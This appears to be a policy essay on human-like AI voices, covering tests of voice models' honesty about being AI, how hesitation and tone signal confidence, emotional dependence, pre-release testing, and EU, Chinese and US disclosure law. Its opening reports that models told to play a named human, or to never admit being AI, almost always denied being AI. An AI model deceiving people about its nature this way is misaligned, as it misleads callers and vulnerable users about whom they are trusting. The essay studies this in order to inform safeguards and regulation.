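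| Instructions | Example | Answers that clearly said the model was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models, but much lower for Hume's |
| Role-play | Be a 20-year-old woman called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
| Immersive | Be Jane and never break character | Lower still |
| Adversarial | Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

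GPT-4o was consistently more truthful when spoken to than when prompted in text, while Hume's model did better in speech under some instructions and worse under others. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way in speech as it did in text tests.

The researchers also tried adding a line telling the models to always say they were AI when asked. In speech, GPT-4o then answered truthfully more often under every kind of instruction, but Hume's model barely changed. When the instructions also told the models to hide that they were AI, the share of truthful answers stayed below 25% and was often zero.

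The role-play results are worrying because the instructions were ordinary. A company that gives its phone agent a woman's name and an age could unintentionally end up with an agent that claims to be human. Longer descriptions of the character lowered truthfulness further, but length may not be the reason. The longer descriptions included instructions to answer surveys as an average member of the public would, and suggested phrases such as "I dunno", which encourages evasive answers.

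Each test consisted of one question in English, and newer voice models have since surpassed the ones tested, so today's rates could be quite different. Gausen and colleagues suggest that developers reward models in training for being honest about being AI, train them on instructions designed to stop them from doing so, or add a filter that catches evasive answers. Developers can update a filter quickly, but attackers may find ways round it. Training may make a model overdo disclosure and keep starting sentences with "As an AI", which would annoy people who never doubted that they were talking to one.

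The main weakness of this approach is that it only helps people who ask whether they are talking to an AI. If one in 20 mistaken callers asks, the other 19 stay mistaken, even if the AI always answers truthfully. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that a parent who hears a cloned voice and a ransom demand may never consider that the voice is an AI. A notice at the start of a call reaches everyone who is listening, so it makes sense to have both, with truthful answers as a backup if a business omits the notice.

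Neither measure would tell the woman asking about ibuprofen how far to trust this particular answer.

### Sounding only as sure as the answer deserves

People judge a speaker's certainty partly by how they sound. According to research summarised in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), speakers sound more confident when they talk faster, louder and at a lower pitch, with few pauses and falling intonation at the end.

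Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, tested three such cues in synthetic speech. They produced eight sentences that began with "I think", such as "I think that's the more accurate version", at three pitches and three speeds, with an "uh" at the start, in the middle or not at all. Thirty-four people rated the 216 resulting clips from very hesitant to very confident.

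Kirkland and colleagues found that fast, low-pitched speech without an "uh" sounded most confident, and slow, high-pitched speech with an "uh" in the middle sounded least confident. The "uh" had the largest effect. They suggest that designers could use fillers for large changes in apparent certainty and pitch and pace for small ones, because the three effects roughly added up. But the clips all used one man's voice, and listeners only rated how sure he sounded, without having to decide whether to believe him.

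An assistant could say "uh" when it is unsure. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to use fillers only when they match its actual confidence. But listeners may not take a filler as a warning. In the freight experiment by Xu and colleagues, fillers made drivers more willing to accept a load.

Listeners may also explain hesitation away. In *Pardon my disfluency* (2023), Kirkland, Gustafson and Székely played people short lectures in a synthetic voice. Listeners rated the speaker's competence at 5.69 out of 7 when he was fluent, but at 3.38 when he repeated himself eight times in unusual places. Another group, who heard the same lectures with a short apology for being nervous, rated him 5.13 when fluent and 4.81 when he repeated himself, a difference small enough to be chance. Each group had only 16 people, but the result suggests that users will probably not take an assistant's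 "um" as a sign of doubt if they decide that designers added it to make the assistant sound human.

Changing how fast a voice speaks can also have effects that designers don't expect. Leschanowsky and Sergeeva studied spoken requests for permission, like those an app might make before using someone's data. When they altered the speed of the words "Accept" and "Decline", people became more likely to accept, and the researchers found the effect harder to control than they had predicted.

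Words are a clearer way to express doubt, and pace and tone can support them. For the ibuprofen question, an assistant might say at a normal pace that ibuprofen and blood thinners together can cause serious bleeding. It could then pause, slow down a little, and say that it doesn't know which blood thinner she takes or what else she has been prescribed. It could then tell her firmly not to take the tablet until she has asked a pharmacist. The doubt then applies only to the missing details, and she isn't left wondering whether the warning itself is uncertain.

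This only works if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues say that language models often sound confident by default and can't reliably express uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports some progress with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. At first, the model often expressed high confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. After special training, it expressed low confidence in many of the wrong answers, and a standard penalty for misplaced confidence fell from 4.99 to 0.50.

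*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) suggests that models could also convey confidence through intonation, pitch and hesitation. In a system like GPT-Live, the text model that works out an answer would have to pass its confidence to the voice model along with the words.

Expressing doubt can also fail by making people more cautious about all of an assistant's answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which people accepted fewer AI answers when the AI hedged, but were no more accurate. Hedging helps only if the assistant does it much more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

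Suppose a voice assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and expresses doubt about seven of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. A user who checks only the doubtful answers makes 16 checks and catches seven mistakes. If the assistant had expressed doubt about 16 answers at random, the same number of checks would catch one or two. But the assistant still gives three wrong answers without expressing doubt, and once the user has learned to rely on its doubts, they may trust those three more than before.

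The user also needs another source of help when the AI is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites another experiment in which people saw the AI's confidence in each recommendation and followed the high-confidence ones more often. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. If a voice assistant says it is unsure about a drug, that helps someone who can call a pharmacist much more than someone who has to guess.

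### Less warmth and shorter sessions

In their experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that warm wording made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers. They think this probably happened because participants were uncertain, as people often are about medicines, money and law. Designers could therefore make an assistant less warm when it advises on these subjects. But a cooler tone may not lead more people to check answers, because whether participants checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots.

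Other research on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted an outgoing AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse, and another in which warmth didn't make people more accepting of chatbots. All of this research is about wording, so designers would still have to find out whether a caring tone of voice has the same effect.

Results for the neutral voice in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues suggest that a colder voice may be no safer. Matching the tone to the task seems better. An assistant could sound sympathetic when a user describes a bereavement, then more matter-of-fact when she asks how many sleeping tablets she can take.

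Some systems can also copy a user's mood, and designers could limit this. When a user sounds afraid, the system can respond helpfully by speaking more slowly and clearly. If it starts to sound frightened too, it may seem to confirm that there is something to fear. None of the experiments described so far tested this kind of mirroring separately, so the suggestion to limit it is based on judgement.

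Designers could more easily stop a voice from claiming feelings. The voice could say "that sounds frightening" without claiming to have worried about the user all day. This might reduce dependence, which in the ChatGPT trial was associated with believing that the chatbot shared the user's emotions. Dropping these claims would take little away from an assistant for everyday questions, but more from a companion app, because some of its users want a character who says it misses them.

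Limits on session length are harder to judge. Nobody in the ChatGPT trial talked for hours a day, so the trial can't show whether a limit of, say, an hour would help. A fixed cut-off could also end a conversation while someone is describing thoughts of suicide. A gentler option is for the AI to stop prolonging conversations, for example by not ending every reply with a question. A company could test this by randomly choosing which users get the change and comparing how the two groups feel after a month.

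### Sources and transcripts

A transcript and a list of sources on a screen would let listeners check an answer as easily as readers can. But some people won't use them, just as some participants in Yazan and colleagues' study never looked anything up.

Sources can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. For the ibuprofen question, a useful source would be the two or three sentences about painkillers from the leaflet for the woman's blood thinner, shown next to the transcript. The address of a large health website would look reassuring but take her much longer to check.

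In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who consulted a second AI tended to give more accurate answers, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose which sources to consult, so those who asked a second AI may simply have been better at using AI. Two assistants trained on the same web pages could also make the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

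Having to look at a screen makes speech somewhat less convenient, since people often talk to an assistant while they drive or cook. A transcript also leaves a record on the woman's phone that her husband could find, including anything she said about her drinking. She should be able to delete the transcript or turn transcription off.

Blind users need sources they can hear. The assistant could name its source aloud, read out the relevant passage on request, and send a link that works with a screen reader. Hearing a source for every answer would quickly become tedious, so designers might have the assistant read one out automatically only for risky subjects.

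Another way to encourage checking is to make people think before they hear the answer, for example by asking for their own view first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that this kind of "cognitive forcing" may reduce overreliance, but it takes effort. An assistant could reasonably ask the woman what her doctor told her about painkillers, but few people would accept a similar question before a weather forecast.

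### Testing before release

Developers could find out which of these measures work before they release a voice. A test like OpenAI's "emotional reliance" score for GPT-Live can detect replies that express a need for the user, but it doesn't measure how the model's replies affect people.

A better test would randomly assign people to different voices and measure overreliance as the stronger experiments do, by including some deliberately wrong answers and recording what participants thought before they heard the AI's answers. The developer would also have to correct the wrong answers before participants left. Some participants should be blind or elderly, because a safeguard that relies on a screen or on good hearing may fail them.

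The number of people needed is manageable. Suppose one voice leads people to accept wrong advice a share *p*₁ of the time and another a share *p*₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the developer needs roughly this many people for each voice, if each makes one decision:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the shares are 45% and 55%, a test would need about 390 people per voice to detect the difference. A company whose product talks with millions of people a week could easily recruit them.

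Severe emotional dependence is harder to detect because it may be rare. If it affects one user in 1,000, a group of 390 has only about a one-in-three chance of including an affected user. A developer would need to study thousands of people over several weeks to detect it, and keep monitoring users after release.

Whether companies run such tests depends partly on commercial pressure. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. Workers described strong pressure to adopt generative AI and very little guidance on how human-like it should be. One product manager described the mood as "evolve or die". A user-experience worker whose superiors wanted more human-like output cited research to them showing that users had little interest in it.

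An engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for a human-like AI without being able to define what it is to be human. Another said that guidelines for one version of a model might not apply to the next. Only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models, and the discussions took place before the current generation of voices. They are therefore better evidence about the industry in general than about teams that build voices now.

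The workers' concerns also depended on their jobs. Of the 35 remarks Díaz and colleagues collected about hazards that could lead to fraud and abuse, 27 came from the policy workers, though the group included only three policy analysts. Engineers, who usually design the tests, talked more about accuracy. A company that leaves testing to its engineers could therefore release a voice that answers questions well without considering how fraudsters might use it.

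## What the law requires of human-like voices

The European Union, China and the United States all allow AI voices that sound human. Their rules mostly concern what companies tell people, and companies have stricter duties when AI companions, children or software that detects emotions are involved. A lifelike voice can still bring extra duties, because some rules apply only if people could mistake the AI for a human.

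### Spoken notices in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best guide until cases reach the court.

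The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. If a restaurant rents an AI receptionist, the developer must build in the notice. This matters because the business using the AI may want to leave the notice out, as a lender might if the notice made its loan sales collapse. If the restaurant commissions its own receptionist and runs it under its own name, the restaurant is the provider.

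For phone calls, the European Commission suggests opening with a plain spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can support the statement but can't replace it. An inaudible watermark, a line in the terms and conditions, or a vague word like "assistant" on its own isn't enough. The Chinese freight bot that introduced itself as "intelligent customer service", and then as the dispatcher, would probably not meet this standard.

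AI agents that carry out tasks for somebody must also say whom they are acting for. If an agent phones a hairdresser to book an appointment, it has to tell the receptionist that it is an AI and which customer it represents.

One notice at the start that the voice is an AI is usually enough. The Commission expects repeated reminders where people are more likely to be misled or become attached. Its examples include AI companions, conversations with children or people in distress, and advice about health or money. The assistant that discusses ibuprofen might therefore have to keep reminding the woman that it is an AI, although she already knows.

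The system must also identify itself when a user asks what it is or when the conversation suggests the user is confused. This goes further than the rule Gausen and colleagues proposed, which would let an AI companion describe its childhood without correcting the user. The models they tested would have done badly under the EU rule, because they almost never identified themselves as AI when instructed to hide it. Providers will have to ensure that a customer's instructions can't stop the system from answering truthfully.

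According to the Commission, the notice should help people avoid overreliance and adjust how much they trust the system. It may not achieve this, since a label made practically no difference to how much a text chatbot persuaded people who already knew it was an AI.

A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

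Article 50 also requires developers to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission allows an exception for live speech that nobody records or stores, if marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know that the voice is AI. Many businesses record their calls, so they probably couldn't use this exception.

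The Act doesn't require researchers to give listeners a notice if they build a voice only to test whether people can tell it from a human's. A notice would ruin these experiments, whose results regulators need.

### When an AI is "obvious"

A company doesn't need to tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission lists vocal tone among the relevant factors and contrasts a robot voice with a genuinely human-sounding one. In principle, a company can therefore become subject to this duty by making a voice more lifelike.

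The Commission reads the exception so narrowly that the voice will seldom determine whether it applies. There must be almost no doubt that the speaker is an AI, and it isn't enough that people know such systems exist. A company also can't rely on the exception if the system is open to the public and some users, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, would find it less obvious that they are talking to an AI.

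Suppose a company sells a kitchen speaker that only controls the oven and announces in a flat, clipped voice when the timer has finished. It would probably be exempt from telling users they are dealing with AI, because the Commission gives AI in home appliances as an example of an obvious case, provided it only operates the appliance. If the company then gives the speaker a lifelike voice and lets it answer any question, including one about ibuprofen, it needs a notice. The lifelike voice weakens the case for an exemption, and so does the open conversation, because a child or a grandfather with dementia might think somebody is there. Going back to the flat voice while keeping the open conversation would probably not restore the exemption.

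The voice matters more when only trained staff use a system. Suppose an AI on a hospital's internal phone line explains to employees how to book leave. If the voice is robotic and staff know about the system, the hospital probably doesn't need to tell callers that they are talking to an AI. If the hospital switches to a lifelike voice that says "um", and human colleagues sometimes answer the same number, an employee could reasonably wonder whether a person or the AI has picked up, so the hospital would need to tell callers. A restaurant's booking line needs a notice whatever the voice sounds like, because anyone can call it.

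The exception therefore gives companies little reason to make public-facing voices sound more robotic. It also concerns only whether people know what they are talking to, so a mechanical voice used by trained staff can qualify even if it gives dangerous advice.

### Emotion recognition and manipulation

Under Article 50, a business that uses software that tries to work out a caller's mood from the sound of her voice must tell her so, at the latest when she is first exposed to it. The Act's definition covers systems meant to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as her face or voice. It doesn't cover guesses based only on the meaning of typed words, so on this point EU law protects people who speak more than people who type, as Bonezzi would like.

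The European Commission points out that Article 50 doesn't require the business to explain why it is running the software, though EU data protection law may. A borrower could learn from the notice that a lender is measuring how anxious she sounds, but not that the lender uses the result to decide when to press her for payment.

Ordinary speech models are a harder case. A model that slows down when a user sounds frightened is responding to emotion in her voice, but its developer could argue that the system's purpose is conversation, not detecting emotion. That argument would be weaker for a companion app advertised as able to sense when a user is lonely.

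Article 5 of the Act, which lists banned practices, prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use software to check whether its staff sound cheerful. The ban doesn't cover customers on the same calls, who are only entitled to a notice.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

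That standard is hard for a voice to meet. Suppose a companion app makes its AI sound tearful whenever a user tries to say goodbye. A regulator could hardly call it significant harm if the user stays for ten more minutes, but might have a case if lonely users start missing work to keep the AI company. The ban fits the ibuprofen answer even less well because, although the harm could be grave, an unintended error in a soothing tone isn't deliberate manipulation.

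### China's rules on emotional AI

China's newest rules focus on attachment. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other government bodies published interim measures on "human-like interaction services". The measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

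The measures cover AI that simulates human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interactions with users, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). They therefore apply to a companion that talks about a user's feelings every night, even if it sounds like a machine, but not to ordinary customer service and work tools with voices that pass for human, such as bots that book tables or summarise reports. The realism of the voice matters less under these rules than under the EU's exception.

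The draft was broader than the final wording, which seems to require both a simulated human personality and emotional interaction. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the draft as covering AI that simulates human personality "and/or" interacts emotionally with people, through text, images, audio, video or other means. That could have included a phone agent with a cheerful personality that never discussed anyone's feelings.

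Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* presents the draft rules, which the Cyberspace Administration released in December 2025, as a response to addiction to AI companions. One proposal was a prompt after two hours of continuous use. Such a prompt is aimed at a small group, since the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day.

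For minors, the final measures forbid content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. With a spoken companion, whether a sentence triggers an extreme response may depend on how the AI says it. A child might be very upset to hear an AI sob "Please don't go", even though the words seem mild in text. A company that checks only transcripts could miss this problem.

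Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the increasingly prominent risks that prompted the measures. Chinese regulators will have to decide how companies can recognise dependence in a user. Inferring it from users' conversations would require companies to monitor the most private ones closely.

Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, address mistaken identity. They require many services to add an audible label to synthetic speech, either a spoken statement or a pattern of sounds. The European Commission wouldn't accept a pattern of sounds alone.

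### American rules on calls and companions

The clearest American rule about AI voices concerns phone calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as artificial or prerecorded voices under the federal robocall law, according to *FCC Makes It Official*, a notice to clients from the law firm Mac Murray & Shuster. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before using an AI voice to call them.

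The ruling applies to both robotic and lifelike voices, so a company can't avoid it by changing how its caller sounds. It covers calls that companies make, but not calls they receive, such as when a customer rings a restaurant and an AI answers. Consenting to calls also doesn't ensure that people know when they are hearing an AI, so someone who ticked a box on a website months ago may still take the caller for a person. The FCC (2024) later proposed to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them. By October 2025 it was also considering whether to loosen several older rules on calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

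States have written most of the rules on AI companions. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports that New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Only the state attorney general can enforce New York's law, while Californians can sue companies themselves. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) compares California's SB 243 with two newer laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

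| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to all users | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the AI is human | If a reasonable person would believe the AI is human | Always, at the start and every three hours |
| Reminders for minors | Every three hours, if the company knows the user is a minor | Every three hours, if it knows or has reason to believe so | Every hour, if it knows so or aims the chatbot at minors |
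| Stand-alone smart speakers | Exempt unless they sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke emotion | Exempt | Exempt on the same terms as in California |

Under the notice rules in California and Oregon, as under the EU's exception, a more lifelike voice makes notice more likely to be required, because a reasonable person is more likely to be misled. Washington requires the notice every time, whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when a user asks.

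An expressive voice could also change how California and Washington treat a smart speaker, because the speaker loses its exemption if its replies are likely to provoke emotion. But the voice alone wouldn't make it a companion, because both states' definitions also require that it can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A speaker with a tender voice would probably stay outside the law if it saved nothing from one day to the next, but it might be covered if it saved details such as its owner's divorce and asked about them the next day.

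Under Oregon's test for minors, a company that can hear a ten-year-old's voice could have "reason to believe" that she is a minor, and so owe her the reminders, when a company that received only her typing would not. She sounds like a child when she speaks, but her typing may look like that of an adult who spells badly.

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states by late August 2026. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum, which publishes the tracker, had counted nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced during the year. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), most companion chatbot laws exempt products whose main purpose isn't companionship, including customer service tools and virtual assistants. These laws therefore do little to protect the woman with the ibuprofen if she asked an ordinary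 assistant.

McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to have safety rules written to exclude some of their key products.

The usual three-hour reminder also reaches very few people. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night may never hear one. Gluck notes that California's law doesn't make clear how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count.

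### Federal proposals

Congress has considered several bills that would add national rules. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act. According to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, chatbots would have to tell users before and during conversations that they aren't talking to a human or a licensed professional. For medical advice, the disclosure about licensing is more useful than the one about being human, because it helps users judge how far to rely on an answer.

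In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that key senators thought it had little chance in its existing form. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement in Congress was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

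Federal action could also weaken state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order asking for recommendations on legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, The Daily Signal reports. But MultiState says the administration asked Congress to keep state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots. State rules for adults who use companions would therefore be more likely to be overridden than rules for minors.

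### Which costs the rules address

The table groups the rules by the harm they could reduce. It leaves out bills that haven't become law.

| Cost | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | Notice at the start and when asked, unless obvious | Audible labels on much synthetic speech | Consent for AI-voice calls; notices from companions in many states |
| Overreliance | Extra reminders for risky advice; ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Not the main concern of the new measures | Few direct rules |
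| Self-disclosure | Notice of emotion recognition, and a ban at work and in education; data protection law | Data protection law | State rules, such as Utah's limits on using some chatbot logs for advertising |
| Dependence | Extra reminders from companions | Named as a risk; content limits for minors | Reminders and suicide-prevention duties for companions, often stricter for minors |

The most specific rules address people mistaking an AI for a human, which is the problem a notice is best suited to fix. For overreliance and dependence, lawmakers mostly require companies to repeat the notice, though the *Gavalas* complaint suggests that people can become attached to something they know is an AI.

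None of the rules in the table requires a company to measure whether its voice leads people to accept wrong answers. The EU's reminders for health and financial advice come closest, but they concern the speaker rather than whether the answer is correct.

### Whether to regulate the voice itself

Lawmakers could go further than requiring a notice and restrict how an AI may sound. A caller may be distracted when the notice plays, and a person with dementia may forget it within a minute, but a robotic voice would remind both of them throughout the call that they are talking to a machine. Such a rule would also be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector could ring the number and listen. A ban on harmful outcomes would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that the voice caused the harm, rather than the words or the user's circumstances.

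Rules about features are also harder to avoid than rules about types of product. A company can claim an exemption by calling its companion a "virtual assistant", but the new label doesn't change how the companion sounds. One bill in Congress, the Addictive Design Act, already regulates features for minors. According to IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026), it treats typing bubbles, avatars, memory of earlier conversations and chats longer than two hours as potentially addictive. IANS's list doesn't include voices. That is a strange omission if the aim is to remove signs of a person at the other end, since a breath or an "um" suggests a person as much as a typing bubble does.

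The evidence for restricting lifelike voices is weak, though. Experiments haven't established that these voices cause more overreliance or dependence, and banning them might lead users to switch to text, where they tend to reveal more about themselves.

A legal limit on realism would also be hard to define. Suppose a law banned any voice that more than 60% of listeners took for human. In the tests by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human when they heard the clones alongside real voices, and 70% when the mix also included weaker AI voices. So the choice of test would decide whether the same clones were legal. A company could choose the test that suited it, and listeners' standards will keep changing.

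Lawmakers could instead ban particular sounds, such as breaths and hesitations. Compliance would be easier to check, but designers would look for other ways to sound human, and an assistant might have good reason to hesitate when it is unsure. Any restriction would also need exemptions for people who use a synthetic copy of their own voice because they can no longer speak. The European Commission already does not require marks on assistive speech that leaves the user's meaning unchanged. In the United States, companies would probably challenge a ban on free-speech grounds, as Google has done over its chatbot's words.

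In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms rather than bans and content restrictions. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with a patchwork of rules that fails to protect children. The argument applies fairly well to voices, because most of the harms attributed to lifelike speech aren't yet documented. It is less convincing on transparency, which can't do much for a child who already knows that the companion she loves is an AI.

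Regulating how voices are used avoids having to define a human-like voice. A government can require consent for sales calls, or ban emotion recognition at work, without restricting the use of the same voice to read out train times. This works well for a system with one purpose, but a general assistant can move from the weather to a drug interaction within a minute, so a rule for medical advice would have to start applying partway through the conversation.

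If the law regulated outcomes, designers could use any voice whose effects they could show to be acceptable. A regulator might require large companies to test, before release, how often listeners accept wrong answers. Severe dependence would be harder to detect with such tests, and lawsuits can address it only after someone has been hurt.

The case for regulating the voice itself is strongest when an AI agent copies the listener's own voice. People trusted such a clone more than another voice even when they knew the speaker was an AI, so an ordinary AI disclosure wouldn't remove the extra trust. Article 50 of the EU AI Act makes businesses label cloned speech as artificial, but the label doesn't have to identify whose voice was copied. A ban on copying a listener's voice without consent would burden honest companies very little, and it wouldn't require anyone to decide how human an AI voice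 may sound.
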